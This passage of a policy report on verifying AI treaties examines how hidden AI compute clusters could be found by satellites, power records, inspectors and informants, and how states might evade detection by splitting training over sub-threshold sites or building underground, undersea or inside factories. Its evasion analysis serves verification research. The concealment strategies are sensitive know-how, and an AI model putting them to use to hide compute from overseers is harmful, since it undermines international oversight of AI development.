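| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Towers, or several large chillers | Factories, large hospitals | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | One or two air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | Between 335 and 30,000 |
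| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Small condensers | Nearly half of commercial buildings | 10,000 to 30,000 |

Pilz and Heim gave no figure for 1 MW, so the table's range for that size is based only on the counts above and below it. All the counts predate most of the AI building boom. A database from the market research firm 451 Research, which runs to early 2026, lists more than 13,000 data centers in 130 countries, including cryptocurrency mines. That is consistent with the estimate for 0.1 MW, although the database focuses on commercial operators.

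Some methods depend less on the size of the building. Aircraft and drones can take pictures from the side and with centimeter detail, which helps with sites of a few megawatts, but they need permission to fly over the country. Ground sensors can pick up stray electromagnetic signals or the vibration of compressors and fans, but somebody has to place them near the suspected site. Koopmanschap and Barten think these sensors can help confirm a suspicion but are useless for a search. Intercepting internet traffic is not much better, because the heavy traffic of a training run stays inside the cluster, and an owner who disconnects the cluster from the internet leaves nothing to intercept.

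### Fifty false alarms for one cluster

Look-alikes matter because hidden clusters are rare. Suppose a country has 5,000 buildings that could plausibly hold an AI cluster, and one of them does. A method that always flags a real cluster but also flags 1 percent of the other buildings would produce one correct flag and about 50 false alarms.

chance that a flag is right = correct flags ÷ all flags = 1 ÷ 51 ≈ 2%

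If one of 5,000 candidate sites is a real cluster, a method with a true positive rate of 100 percent and a false positive rate of 1 percent will flag about 51 sites, and 50 of those flags will be wrong. That is still progress, but whether it is enough depends on what the investigators can do next. A government searching its own territory can send an inspector to 51 addresses in a few weeks, whereas a foreign government would have to ask for 51 inspections and would be embarrassed when 50 of them found nothing. Baker and colleagues also think satellite images are most useful when combined with inspections of suspect sites.

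A second method can shorten the list. Suppose that electricity records clear 95 percent of the innocent buildings and keep 90 percent of the real clusters. About 2.5 false alarms remain, and a flag is right about one time in four:

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 2.5) ≈ 26%

Koopmanschap and Barten's calculation depends on treating photographs and electricity records as independent, which probably makes detection look easier than it is. A chip factory, for example, has a lot of cooling equipment and a steady load, so a building that looks like a data center in a photograph is more likely than average to look like one in its electricity records.

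Smaller clusters fit in more buildings, so searching for them produces more false alarms. If 50,000 buildings could hold a 1 MW cluster, the same 1 percent false-positive rate gives 500 false alarms. The method would also be less accurate at that size, because the buildings look more alike.

For a flag among 5,000 candidates to be right half the time, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.02 percent, or one building in 5,000. Researchers would struggle to measure a rate that low. If a classifier flags none of 300 ordinary buildings, we can be 95 percent confident only that its false positive rate is below about 1 percent. Showing that the rate is below 0.02 percent with the same confidence takes about 15,000 ordinary buildings with no false alarms.

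### What would move the line at 10 MW

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure rests on one open study. They say the study shows that detection is possible at 10,000 H100e but sets no lower bound, and that intelligence agencies may do better. The study also describes sites that nobody was hiding. For an owner who does want to hide a data center, *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) rates disguising it as an ordinary industrial building as easier than putting it under the sea or underground.

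There is no physical limit on detection at 10 MW. A satellite image with 30-centimeter pixels shows a single chiller on a supermarket roof as clearly as one of the chillers at Abilene. Small sites are hard to identify because their chillers look like those on ordinary buildings. Analysts can partly make up for this by using maps and business registers to rule out supermarkets and hotels. If they find a chiller on a windowless shed and can't explain it from the registers, the site is worth a second look at any size. How much this would reduce the size of the smallest site they can find depends on the quality of the registers, which a rival state controls in its own territory.

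There are also reasons to think 10 MW is too low. Epoch AI expects to miss many sites below 100 MW, and the Federation of American Scientists study expressed doubt that analysts could find even very large ones from scratch. xAI's 17 MW cluster in Atlanta is in a shared building that looks like any other data center.

The line is also set in megawatts, so the computing power that fits under it rises as chips become more efficient. Google's Omaha campus has about 199,000 H100e on 237 MW of IT power, or 8,400 for every 10 MW. Epoch AI projects that it will have 904,000 on 395 MW in 2028, or nearly 23,000 for every 10 MW. A 10 MW site full of Rubin chips would hold about 35,000 H100e. Running all year at 35 percent of peak speed, it could perform almost 8 × 10^26 operations on 8-bit numbers, several times what most of this year's Claude models took to train. Rubin is 4.4 times slower on 16-bit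 numbers by Nesov's figure, so the site could perform about 1.7 × 10^26 of those operations, still more than most of those models took.

A better test would concentrate on the sizes that Clymer's sample left out. The 451 Research database has more than 100 data points on each facility, so researchers could draw known sites of 1 to 3, 3 to 10 and 10 to 30 MW, perhaps 60 of each, and mix them with 15,000 hospitals, cold stores, factories and other ordinary buildings. Analysts and current image models would get the same pictures without names. The test would produce a curve of the true positive rate against size, with the false alarms at each point. This curve would replace a single number based on four misses, although these data centers are on the market and a secret site may look different.

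If analysts found most sites between 3 and 10 MW with few false alarms, the detection limit would drop to about 3 MW. If they missed a good share of those between 10 and 30 MW, it would rise. With chips improving 1.6 times a year, a 3 MW site would have as much computing power in about two and a half years as a 10 MW site has now, which would cancel the gain from the lower limit. With algorithms also improving threefold a year, the gain would last about nine months for a fixed capability.

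## Spreading one cluster over many small sites

Every method of finding clusters works best on a single large site. In Scher and Thiergart's example, an owner instead divides 100,000 chips among twenty sites of about 6 MW each, and satellites may start to miss data centers below 10 MW. Getting the twenty sites to train one model together is harder than dividing the chips.

### What the sites have to exchange

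A language model consists mainly of parameters, numbers that training adjusts a little at every step. In ordinary data-parallel training, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes different text. Each group then computes a gradient, which lists how to change each parameter. The groups average their gradients and all apply the average, so their copies stay identical.

A gradient is as long as the model itself. For a model with 72 billion parameters, at 32 bits each, it contains:

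72 × 10^9 × 32 bits ≈ 2.3 × 10^12 bits

A site that uploads 110 megabits a second, nearly twice the average for American internet connections, would need almost six hours to send one gradient. A server with eight modern chips does its share of the computing for a step in about 40 seconds, so it would be idle more than 99 percent of the time. Distance matters much less than capacity, because a signal crosses 1,000 km of fiber in 5 milliseconds and even a high-latency connection adds only about a tenth of a second.

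An owner can therefore either build much faster links between the sites or find a way to train while sending much less.

### Ten gigawatts over 23 power plants

Epoch AI worked out the cost of faster links in a 2025 article on decentralized training. It examined whether a company that couldn't get 10 GW of power in one place could still use that much for a single training run. Its hypothetical design puts data centers beside the 23 gas plants with spare capacity in the eastern United States and joins them with 4,800 km of dedicated fiber. The data centers would hold 3.7 million chips in total, which could perform 5 × 10^28 operations in 100 days at 30 percent of peak speed.

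The model in this design has 72 trillion parameters, a thousand times as many as in the example above. Each step takes about five seconds of computing, and Epoch AI allowed a quarter of a second for the exchange, so that the run would take at most five extra days. At 16 bits per parameter, the gradient is about 1.15 petabits (a petabit is 10^15 bits). With links of 6 petabits a second, the exchange takes:

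1.15 ÷ 6 + 0.024 seconds of travel time ≈ 0.22 seconds

Each link would need thirty times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. Even so, Epoch AI put the cost of the network at $410 million, mostly for burying the fiber, compared with about $90 billion for the buildings and $150 billion for the racks. It concluded that the design was technically feasible but that companies would prefer single campuses until they needed several gigawatts. Splitting a run adds engineering work, permits and points of failure.

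Developers already train models across several sites, though on a smaller scale. NVIDIA trained a model with 340 billion parameters in two data centers about 1,000 km apart, with about 1,500 chips in each, at over 96 percent of the speed of a single site. OpenAI has confirmed that it used several clusters for GPT-4.5, according to *multicluster training*, a page of technical notes.

Epoch AI's design would do little to hide a cluster. Its sites range from about 300 to 800 MW, and the smallest would hold 110,000 chips, so each would be among the easiest data centers to see from orbit. Burying thousands of kilometers of fiber would also require permits in many places. Epoch AI considered using a thousand or more sites, but thought very small sites would offer little advantage, except perhaps for concealment.

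### Sending less

One of the two main ways to reduce traffic between sites is DiLoCo, a method introduced in 2023. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites average the accumulated changes. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), sites can train for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality.

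The other way is to compress what the sites send. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 72 billion parameters that contributors trained over the internet in return for rewards. From each block of 4,096 values, a site sent only the 64 largest, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. This reduced each block from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of 146. Each site stored most of what it left out and added it to later updates. The sites also exchanged updates only once every 30 steps, so in total they sent about 4,400 times less data than in ordinary data-parallel training.

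Lidin and colleagues report that an exchange took 70 seconds after every 20 minutes of computing, so the chips were busy 94.5 percent of the time. This doesn't fit the connection speeds they report, which are at most 110 megabits a second for uploads and 500 for downloads. At those speeds, a site would need over two minutes to upload its own changes and ten more to download those of 19 others, leaving the chips busy about 62 percent of the time. The 70 seconds would fit if the speeds were in megabytes a second, which would make them eight times faster. The method works either way, but the sites may have needed much faster connections than the paper implies.

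Communicating less makes training less efficient, because the copies drift apart between exchanges and their average is worse than a single well-trained copy. Epoch AI estimates that going from one copy to eight is like losing a third of the computing power, and that 10,000 copies might need six times as much computation for the same result. By the same extrapolation, twenty copies would need about 1.8 times as much. Twenty sites of 5,000 H100s would then take two months to match a 10^26 run that a single cluster of the same total size could finish in one. Scher and Thiergart were more optimistic, allowing for 30 percent in extra costs. The penalty shrinks for larger models, so the actual figure could be closer to theirs.

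Small sites also run short of memory, since each must hold a whole copy of the model. Several sites can instead split one copy, with each doing part of the calculation and passing its results to the next, but then they have to communicate within every step.

The later stages of training are easier to split. In reinforcement learning, much of the computing goes into running the model on practice problems, and separate sites can do this with slightly outdated copies of the model. Prime Intellect, a company that develops decentralized training, used more than 800 machines this way for one model.

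### What people have trained over the internet

The table shows four of the most notable public runs. Computation is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Hardware | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 14 sites with 8 H100s each | 6 × 10^22 |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | About 17 sites at a time with 8 B200s each | 5 × 10^23 |
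| Orion-100B (mid-2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 48 separate A100s | 7 × 10^20 |
| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 330 contributors, mostly with consumer GPUs | 3 × 10^22 |

Covenant-72B is the largest of these that developers have trained in full. The run began on September 12, 2025, according to Templar's *Checkpoint One*, and took less than six months. On common tests the model roughly matches LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a data center in 2023. The newsletter issue *ImportAI 449* (2026) said people would have enjoyed a model like this in 2023 or 2024 but might find it old-fashioned now.

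Orion-100B has more parameters but was only a test, which its developers stopped after two days because of the cost (Cruz, *Orion-100B*). They had split each copy of the model among 16 machines in five American data centers, and training ran at about 65 percent of the speed of machines in one place. The company Pluralis Research reports in *Agora* (2026) that the Pluralis-8B run lasted 40 days at 63 percent of the efficiency of a centralized H100 run.

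These runs show that the methods work, but on a small scale. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could do all the computing for Covenant-72B in under two days. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the computation used in decentralized runs was growing about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. At those rates, decentralized runs would catch up in five and a half years, but Epoch doubted that such projects could gather as much computing power as the frontier developers this decade. A government spreading chips it already owns over many small sites would not have this problem.

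### Sites below a reporting threshold

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute imagined an extreme case in which a developer keeps every site at or below 16 H100e, the threshold in the strictest draft agreement. The sites have ordinary connections of 100 megabits a second, and the developer has about two years to finish.

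Rahman built a simulator that multiplies several losses together. Exchanging updates infrequently reduces useful computing by 2 to 10 percent, and compressing them reduces it by about 1 percent. Averaging many copies of the model is usually the largest loss, at 10 to 85 percent. The simulator also corrects for small sites being unable to hold a large model, which forces the developer to train a small one for longer than is useful.

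| Target (operations) | Sites | Efficiency | Hardware cost | Centralized run of equal quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | 80% | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | 34 | 37% | $31 million | 6 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | 625 | 15% | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | 39% | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

Rahman concludes that developers could exceed every existing or proposed limit on training runs using hardware that falls below every proposed reporting threshold. Those limits include 10^24 operations in the draft treaty, 10^25 in the European Union's AI Act and 10^26 in California's SB 53.

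The conclusion is strongest at the top of the table. At 10^26, the developer would need about 75,000 H100s for two years, while the same chips in one data center could train an equally good model in about nine days, by the arithmetic in the previous section. The efficiency column doesn't show this gap, apparently because it leaves out the time chips spend waiting for data. Rahman based the losses on experiments with at most 16 copies of models of up to 16 billion parameters, and extrapolated to as many as 250 times more copies. Rahman acknowledges that the figures above 10^26 are very uncertain. The simulator also assumes that the developer has tens of trillions of tokens of good text for the largest runs.

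Much of the result depends on the two years. Rahman derives a limit from how quickly a long run becomes outdated:

longest useful run = 1 ÷ (growth rate of hardware + growth rate of software + growth rate of spending)

At today's rates this gives about four and a half months. If an agreement slowed hardware progress to 6 percent a year, software progress to 50 percent and spending growth to 3 percent, it would give 740 days. Rahman thinks a six-month run would also break the limits, but the developer would need at least four times as many sites.

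Someone willing to train for two years could also use a single site. About 500 H100s in one building could perform 10^25 operations in that time while drawing 0.5 to 0.7 MW, and a satellite search would probably not find them. Splitting a cluster that small would mainly help its owner evade rules that require registering small groups of chips. Splitting would do more to prevent satellite detection of a far more powerful cluster, such as the one spread over twenty 6 MW sites.

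Even Covenant-72B would have exceeded the draft treaty's threshold, because each participant's server counts as about 18 H100s by the chip speeds Rahman uses.

### More places to be caught

The usual reply is that every additional site gives investigators another chance. If they have the same chance *p* of finding each of *n* sites, and the chances are independent:

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − p)^n

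Suppose investigators would have a 90 percent chance of finding a single 100 MW site. Splitting it into twenty 5 MW sites improves the owner's odds of avoiding detection only if the chance of finding each site is below 11 percent. With 625 sites, even a 0.5 percent chance of finding each one would give investigators a 96 percent chance of finding at least one.

The chances of detecting each site are probably not independent, however. If photographs can't distinguish one 5 MW site from a factory, they probably can't distinguish the other nineteen either. With many thousands of similar buildings in the country, investigators would also have to pick the real site out of the false alarms. So adding sites helps satellite analysts little if they can barely detect each one, but it helps more with methods that don't depend on building size.

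Rahman points out that a small team could run one secure data center, but hundreds of sites need many people to buy, install and repair equipment, and any of them could reveal the cluster. Rahman rates whistleblower programs as highly effective against private developers but not against states, because a program run by one country can't easily reach insiders in another.

Splitting a run also requires buying more chips, because training becomes less efficient. Rahman estimates that at 10^25 operations, a split run costs about three times as much as centralized training. The extra purchases would create more chances to detect missing chips through a chip registry.

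Network traffic is a weaker clue. Inspectors might notice dedicated fiber between large sites, but Rahman's small sites can reach 10^25 operations with connections of less than 40 megabits a second each, well below the average American download speed. Most internet traffic is encrypted, so inspectors would have to judge it by volume and destination. Rahman rates such monitoring as having very little effect.

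Finding one site is most useful if it leads investigators to the others, through staff, suppliers or records. Otherwise, they may have a room of servers and no proof that it was part of a larger training run. Newer training methods also continue when some sites drop out, so Rahman recommends inspecting suspected sites at the same time. Under an international agreement, though, a single proven violation could be enough to make the other side respond.

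### Rules for split clusters

Rahman would change the draft treaty so that owners have to register any group of chips that exceeds 16 H100s in either memory or computing speed. Some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed, which lets a small site hold a larger model. Rahman estimates the change would force an evader to run about five times as many sites for the same quality and raise the cost of a 10^25 run by roughly half.

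Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the data that can enter and leave groups of chips at known data centers. Answering users in text takes little traffic, so a limit could allow that while preventing the chips from helping efficiently with a training run elsewhere. Rahman's figures indicate how low the limit would have to be. A 10^25 run across small sites would cost $31 million at 100 megabits a second, $119 million at 30 and $2.8 billion at 10. Inspectors could enforce such a limit only at sites they know about. Rahman rejects slowing everyone's internet connection to reach the hidden ones, because the burden on the public would be extreme.

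## Hiding a cluster on purpose

Splitting a cluster makes each of its buildings less conspicuous, but an owner can also hide the buildings. The rough 10 MW limit for detection applies to clusters that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think that no one can fully rule out a hidden site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100e, although they expect the larger one to be difficult to conceal. They list concealment among the parts of their analysis that need more work.

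Baker and colleagues have a similar doubt about inspections. Inspectors have to know where to go, and they would struggle to find a data center from satellite images and open sources if it were underwater or otherwise hidden and its owner kept secrets well.

### Data centers in mountains, mines and the sea

Companies have already put data centers in most of the places where policy researchers worry that a cluster could be hidden. Xinhua's *China turns ancient caves into big data treasury* (2023) reports that Tencent, a Chinese internet company, built one partly inside a hill in Guizhou province, with room for 300,000 servers, one-sixth of them in tunnels. In Norway, the Lefdal data center occupies a former mine beside a fjord. Its power supply has grown from 20 to 80 MW, according to Datacenter Forum's *Lefdal Mine Datacenter expand power capacity with 60 MW*, and Capacity Media's *Data Centre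 of the Month* describes plans for 200 MW. The mine houses Olivia, a Norwegian supercomputer with AI chips, 60 meters underground, according to Sigma2's *Olivia expands*. In Italy, a data center opened in June 2026 in a working quarry, next to stores of apples and cheese, according to ServerNews' *Первый ЦОД, построенный в действующей шахте, открылся в Доломитовых Альпах* (2026).

| Site | Setting | Scale |
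|---|---|---|
| Tencent, Guizhou | Tunnels in a hill 100 m high | About 50,000 servers in the tunnels |
| Lefdal, Norway | Former mine | 80 MW supply |
| Intacture, Italy | Working quarry, 100 m down | €50 million project |
| Highlander, Hainan | Seabed, 35 m down | Two modules, about 800 servers |
| Highlander, Shanghai | Partly submerged, linked to a wind farm | 2.3 MW in May 2026, 24 MW planned |

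All of these owners publicized their sites. Chinese state television showed Tencent's tunnels under construction, with five entrances about 15 meters high, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Tencent plans huge bomb shelter data center in Guizhou*. The examples are good evidence that the engineering works at tens of megawatts in a mine and a few megawatts at sea, but they can't show whether anyone could do the same in secret.

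### Under a mountain

Building underground hides the halls from satellites, and it can hide other equipment too. Lefdal put its new transformers in separate caverns to protect them from intruders and drones, which would also keep them out of satellite images. A 132-kilovolt connection still links the mine to the regional grid, though, and the utility knows its customer. An owner can avoid the utility by generating power on site, but engines and turbines need air and an exhaust, so vents have to reach the surface. Nuclear reactors need neither. Scher and Thiergart note that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors, each with an electrical output in the tens to low hundreds of megawatts. They think it would be hard but feasible for a state to set up hundreds of megawatts covertly.

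A hidden cluster also has to get rid of its heat. Wasil and colleagues call infrared imaging particularly promising against concealed data centers because the heat is difficult to mask. That is true of heat that leaves through air shafts, which would appear as warm spots on a cold hillside. Heat is easier to hide in water. About 240 liters of water a second, warmed by 10 °C, would carry away 10 MW, and a river flowing at 100 cubic meters a second would be only 0.02 °C warmer once that water had mixed in. The surface could be several degrees warmer close to the outlet, so an analyst would look along the nearest bank rather than at the mountain.

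Koopmanschap and Barten give a floor area of about 2,000 square meters for 10,000 H100e. Digging out a hall that size with a 6-meter ceiling means removing 12,000 cubic meters of rock, which is about 32,000 tonnes, or 1,600 loads for a 20-tonne truck. Access tunnels would add more. In a forested valley, that much fresh rock would show in free satellite images, but a large quarry can move that much in a few weeks.

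Cost is a weak obstacle to building a cluster underground. *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026) cites an estimate by Larry Hall, who owns a bunker company in Kansas, that a new underground data center in the United States costs more than $2,000 per square foot, twice the cost above ground. At that price, the 2,000-square-meter hall would cost about $43 million instead of $21 million. By Rahman's figures, the hardware for 10,000 H100e costs around $440 million, so going underground would add about 5 percent. Hall's prices are one seller's estimate and leave out power and cooling. Even if the true extra cost were four times as large, it would be less than the 30 percent that Scher and Thiergart allow for splitting a training run.

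The longer construction time is a bigger drawback. Hall expects an underground site to take over three years to build, compared with one and a half to three years above ground. Once the site is running, though, technicians can repair the machines much as they would anywhere else.

Burying a data center is also becoming less suspicious. Iranian drones hit several Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain early in 2026, and governments and companies in the Gulf are now considering hardened and perhaps underground sites, according to Inside Telecom's *IRGC's AWS, Oracle Strikes Accelerated GCC's AI Data Centers' Militarization*. ServerNews' *Traysar и Armada разрабатывают быстрозакапываемые ИИ ЦОД для американских военных* (2026) describes two companies developing small AI data centers for the American military to bury quickly with a truck-mounted drill. If many owners bury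 data centers to protect them from missiles, a tunnel entrance with a power line will be weak evidence that its owner is cheating.

### Under the sea

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, by Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, considers an undersea cluster of 100,000 H100e. The cluster would need 150 to 200 MW, which would take 75 to 100 sealed 2 MW modules spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares of seabed. Nobody has verifiably run a fully submerged module of nearly 2 MW. Microsoft's Project Natick, which spent two years on the seabed off Orkney, drew 240 kW.

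Reports of China's progress need careful reading. Tom's Hardware's *China says 'world's first' offshore wind-powered underwater data center has entered full operation* describes the Shanghai project as a 24 MW facility that cost $226 million, but Teague and colleagues found that only 2.3 MW was operating in May 2026. If the $226 million covers all 24 MW, the cost is about $9 million per megawatt, close to Epoch AI's estimate for ordinary American data center buildings. If it covers only the first stage, the cost per megawatt is over ten times higher.

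A finished undersea cluster would be very hard to detect from orbit. Neither optical nor radar satellites can usefully image a module 35 meters down. Teague and colleagues calculate that in a current of 0.17 meters a second, slower than usual in coastal water, even 200 MW of heat would warm the surface by at most 0.3 °C, which is within natural variation. Satellites once traced warm water for up to 100 km from a South Korean nuclear plant, but that plant was about thirty times larger and released its water at the surface.

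Sound carries better, and a floating microphone could probably pick up the steady hum of the cluster's transformers, at 100 or 120 cycles a second, from 5 to 20 km away. Territorial waters extend 22 km from the coast, so somebody would have to place the microphone inside them. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies, so investigators would probably need a small underwater vehicle with sonar to confirm that the source was a data center. An alert navy could detect that vehicle.

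An undersea cluster is easiest to detect during construction. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, and therefore large pressure hulls, and their shipyards are visible to satellites. Perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the power cables. These ships carry transponders, and analysts can use radar images to find one that has switched its transponder off.

Undersea clusters are also hard to repair. In Natick, less than 1 percent of the servers failed, about an eighth of the rate on land. But a large training run also depends on thousands of optical links, which sealed nitrogen doesn't protect as well. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If interruptions increase in proportion to the number of chips, 100,000 H100s would have about one every half hour. To fix some of them,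 a person has to unplug a part and plug it back in. MERICS's *China commercializing energy efficient underwater data centers* notes that undersea, this could mean raising a whole module. The owner would have to install a lot of spare equipment or send ships repeatedly, and a satellite could photograph a ship on any of those trips. Teague and colleagues conclude that an undersea cluster makes sense only for a state that cares more about secrecy than about cost or speed.

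### Inside a factory, a data center or a military base

Teague and colleagues say an ordinary industrial building helps hide a cluster because equipment can arrive in normal deliveries, staff attract no attention, and there is little to photograph during construction. LUMI-AI, a European supercomputer, uses the same kind of site, though openly. According to LUMI, builders have been working inside an old paper mill in Kajaani, Finland, since January 2026 and expect to finish in spring 2027. From above, work like this may not look like construction until the cooling equipment appears outside.

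The owner still has to explain that equipment and the power use. A shut mill would look odd if it started drawing 10 MW around the clock, or if it had new chillers but no timber deliveries. A working factory hides both better, but the cluster has to share the factory's space and power, and the people who work there would know about it.

An ordinary data center provides still better cover, because cooling units, generators and a substation are normal there. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes several ways to hide chips at a site that its owner has declared. Chips could be "hidden in plain sight" in a server room, or in a secret room, or staff could move them ahead of the inspectors. In an ordinary data center, the chips are the main thing left to find, which is why xAI's cluster in a shared Atlanta building was discovered through documents and not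 photographs. The building limits the cluster's size. If its electrical and cooling systems support only racks of 10 kW, the owner has to rebuild them for racks of 100 kW, and other customers may have to leave.

A military base offers guards, a reason for secrecy and an excuse for refusing inspectors. Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, suggests in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* that China could be using a new command complex to hide a cluster. Webster gives this as a personal opinion, citing signs of underground construction and a nearby lake that could cool a cluster and partly mask its heat. Grey Dynamics' *China's Military Ambition Seen in World's Largest Command Center* puts the complex at 1,500 acres, ten times the size of the Pentagon.

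This is speculation. Webster's "preliminary, non-specialist review" found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing at the site. Webster adds that a government running a covert program would hide the evidence, which is reasonable but means that finding nothing can't count against the idea. The lake is also a doubtful advantage. Teague and colleagues calculate that 150 MW of heat would warm the surface of calm water by 0.7 to 2.4 °C, and by more in a shallow lake, so they rule out lakes for undersea-style clusters. Newspapers have also compared the complex with the Pentagon, so it already has the attention of foreign intelligence services.

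### Building slowly

A builder can also avoid notice by spreading the work over many years. A few extra truckloads from a quarry each week, or one transformer a year, would not stand out. Teague and colleagues note that a cable laid before an agreement took effect, or along with ordinary commercial work, would leave no distinguishing sign.

Building slowly makes a hidden cluster less efficient if the chips are bought early. Performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 a year, so chips that wait three years for a finished hall are about a quarter as efficient as new ones. An owner would normally avoid this by digging first and buying the chips last. But if an agreement tracks every new chip from the factory, a state has to acquire its secret chips before the agreement begins, which in practice means deciding to cheat years before it signs.

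Satellite archives also make slow construction harder to hide. Once a tip points to a valley, analysts can go back through years of images of it, including ones nobody found interesting at the time.

### Radar, vibration and gravity

Several instruments can detect underground works without imaging their interiors. Radar satellites work at night and through cloud, and analysts can compare two passes to detect whether the ground has sunk, even by a centimeter or less. Tunnels in soft ground often cause such sinking, but a hall deep in hard rock causes hardly any.

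Drilling and blasting shake the ground much more than a running data center does, so seismic instruments are most likely to detect a site during construction, though they can't be used to distinguish a hall for chips from a road tunnel or a mine. Once the site is running, its owner could dampen the remaining vibration, as Koopmanschap and Barten note.

A cavity also weakens gravity slightly, because it contains air instead of rock. For the 12,000-cubic-meter hall at a depth of 100 meters, with rock at 2,670 kilograms per cubic meter, the missing mass is 3.2 × 10^7 kg. The change directly above is:

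6.67 × 10^-11 × 3.2 × 10^7 ÷ 100² ≈ 2 × 10^-7 meters per second squared

That is about two parts in 100 million of normal gravity, and a good portable instrument can measure it. One kilometer to the side, the change in downward pull is a thousand times smaller, far too little to detect, and from orbit it is smaller still. Gravity measurements could help an inspector who is allowed to walk over the hill check whether the owner has shown every room, but they can't locate the hill in the first place.

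### Informants and inspectors

The people who build and run a hidden cluster are harder to conceal than the site itself. The cluster may transmit almost no data to intercept, but its builders, electricians and managers still have phones, bank accounts and families. Baker and colleagues count national intelligence, including human sources and hacking, among the few methods that need no cooperation from the suspected state.

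They give the number of people whom developers credited on earlier models: 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out construction crews and suppliers' staff. Suppose that a covert project needs 300 people and that each has one chance in a thousand, every year, of revealing it. If those chances are independent, the secret gets out within three years about 59 percent of the time:

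1 − 0.999^900 ≈ 0.59

The one in a thousand is only an illustration, and nobody knows the real figure. A state could lower it by choosing and watching its staff carefully. An agreement could raise it with formal whistleblower programs, in which employees regularly meet foreign inspectors and can report anonymously or for a reward. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well such programs would work, because that depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain.

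An inspector inside a building can quickly tell whether it houses a cluster. A few trucks could carry away sixteen racks of NVIDIA's newest chips, which provide 10,000 H100e, but not the power and liquid cooling equipment they need. Inspectors can also check a building's design for hidden rooms during construction, as they do at nuclear sites. A state can always refuse them entry, but Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat refusal as a violation, so that verifiers would not have to prove what was inside.

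### What nobody has tried

No government or research group has publicly tried to hide a cluster and then had another team look for it. Specialists therefore still disagree about things they could measure, such as how often heat would reveal a hidden site and whether a state could hide a site of 5,000 chips. Teague and colleagues compare the sea with factories and mines as hiding places, but they do detailed calculations only for the sea and cover the alternatives in one paragraph.

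A friendly government could lend a disused mine, an idle factory and space in a commercial data center to a team hiding a real 5 MW load. Searchers would get a budget and a year to search a region of several thousand square kilometers. Some regions would contain no hidden site. The organizers could then add inspections or utility records one at a time to learn how much each helps the search.

Such a trial would be much less useful for learning about informants. The people hiding the load would be taking part in a friendly exercise, so they would have no guilty conscience and no secrets to sell to a foreign government. Evidence on whether somebody would talk has to come from real secret projects, such as the enrichment plant Iran built into a mountain at Fordow.

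## What the search for secret nuclear plants teaches

Iran dug its Fordow plant into a mountain on a military base, and Western intelligence agencies still found it within about three years. Iraq hid a much larger plant for nine years. Both governments were trying to deceive the searchers, who had the support of national intelligence services.

The hardest part of making a nuclear weapon is getting the explosive material. Natural uranium contains only 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope needed for a uranium bomb, and a first weapon takes roughly 25 kg of uranium enriched to about 90 percent. The alternative, plutonium, forms in reactors. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, says in MIT News' *Explained* that a state with enough of either could assemble the bomb in an office building or a big kitchen, where nobody is likely to notice. The search therefore focuses on the plants that make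 the material.

### Six hidden sites

The dates below are approximate, because owners rarely announce when they started.

| Site | Work began | Public or inspectors knew | Years hidden | Size | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarmiya, Iraq | 1982 (program) | 1991 | 9 | Power supply of about 150 MW | A defector, then inspectors, after a war |
| Natanz, Iran | 2000 (program 1987) | 2002 | 2 | Halls for about 50,000 centrifuges | Intelligence agencies and an opposition group |
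| Al Kibar, Syria | 2001 | 2007 | 6 | Reactor of about 25 MW of heat | Photographs from inside |
| Fordow, Iran | 2006 | 2009 | 3 | About 3,000 centrifuges | Western intelligence |
| Yongbyon hall, North Korea | 2009 | 2010 | 1.5 | About 2,000 centrifuges | North Korea showed it to visitors |
| Kangson, North Korea (suspected) | 2002 | 2018 | 16 | Unknown | Intelligence and satellite images |

Iraq used electromagnetic enrichment, which sends a beam of uranium ions through a magnetic field that bends the paths of the lighter ions more sharply. The method takes so much electricity that the United States gave it up soon after the Second World War, and few analysts expected anyone to revive it. The main plant, Tarmiya, got its power through a buried cable from a substation several kilometers away, so satellite photographs showed no power lines leading to it. It needed no fence of its own because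 it stood inside a large military zone. By the rule of thumb for H100s, that substation could supply more than 100,000 chips.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear programs stay civilian, visited Iraq throughout the 1980s. Mauricio Baker's 2023 study, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that Iraq did some of its secret nuclear work in buildings next to the ones they inspected. After the Gulf War, a defector described the enrichment equipment, and in June 1991 an inspection team photographed Iraqi trucks hauling it away. Satellite images helped the inspectors track the equipment, but only after Iraq had lost the war and had to let them in.

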